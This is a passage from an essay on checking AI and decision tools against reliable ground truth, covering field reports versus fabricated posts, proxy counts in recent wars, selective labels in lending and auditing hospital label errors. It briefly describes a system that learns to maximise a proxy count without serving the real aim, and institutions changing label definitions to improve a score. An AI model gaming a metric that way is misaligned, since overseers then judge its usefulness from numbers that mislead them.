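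If a system and the analyst who checks it both rely on the same fabricated posts, they will agree and both be wrong. A soldier who visits a depot and finds it empty provides evidence that doesn't depend on the posts.

Krohley also describes a proxy problem in Iraq, Afghanistan and other recent campaigns. The military could count the members of enemy networks it had removed, but the networks often grew back because of social and political conditions it had not studied. A system that learned to maximise the count could get better at its task without bringing the war closer to an end.

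Krohley, who runs an advisory firm, makes an argument but doesn't compare the accuracy of field reports with that of other sources. Observers can be deceived too, a visit to one village may reveal little about the next, and people may tell an armed soldier what he wants to hear. Field reports therefore need checking against outcomes where these exist. Agencies can score forecasts once the outcomes are known, as researchers did with Canadian analysts' forecasts.

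An idea from medicine may help with questions that events never settle. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) separates patients with known outcomes from those whose recovery nobody could observe. It scores models against the known outcomes for the first group and against experts' guesses for the second. An agency could do the same if its analysts wrote down their judgments before seeing the system's output. The agency should report the two results separately, because matching an expert's guess is much weaker evidence than matching a known outcome.

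### Whether local labels protect local mistakes

An institution that establishes its own ground truth risks building its staff's errors into it. If a hospital's radiologists routinely miss small fractures, the hospital will count a tool's correct detections as false alarms and may reject the tool, even though it detects these fractures better than the staff do.

Selective labels can make such errors permanent. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a cycle in which a lender uses a model to decide whom to accept, learns repayment outcomes only for those people, and trains the next model only on their records. If the first model wrongly rejects everyone from one district, the lender will have no later records that show the mistake.

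Central labels carry the same danger, because a developer's labels also reflect the habits of particular hospitals. The hospital in the 2019 study would have learned less by accepting the published scores, because its own pilot tests led managers to doubt a standard for outlining brain tumours that they had previously used without much question.

A hospital can look for mistakes in its labels by examining the cases where the tool and the labels disagree. In the example where the tool is 95% accurate and the labels are independently wrong 10% of the time, they disagree in 14% of cases. The label is wrong in 9.5% of all cases and the tool in 4.5%, so about two-thirds of the disagreements are mistakes in the labels. Someone from another hospital should judge these cases without knowing which answer came from the tool. That person should also judge some cases where the tool and the label agree,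 since shared mistakes appear only there.

Lenders can occasionally accept a random sample of applicants who fall just below the model's cut-off. They will lose money on some of these loans, but they will find out whether the model is wrong to reject such applicants. A judge can't ethically jail people at random, and a doctor can't withhold an effective treatment to complete a data set, so courts and hospitals have to rely more on outside reviewers and on differences between existing decision-makers.

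Institutions should also record how they define each label, and why, before they see the tool's results. The American hospital may have been right to label an enlarged heart normal for a tool meant to find emergencies. But if it had made that change after a disappointing result, an outsider would have had trouble telling a medical judgment from an attempt to improve the score.
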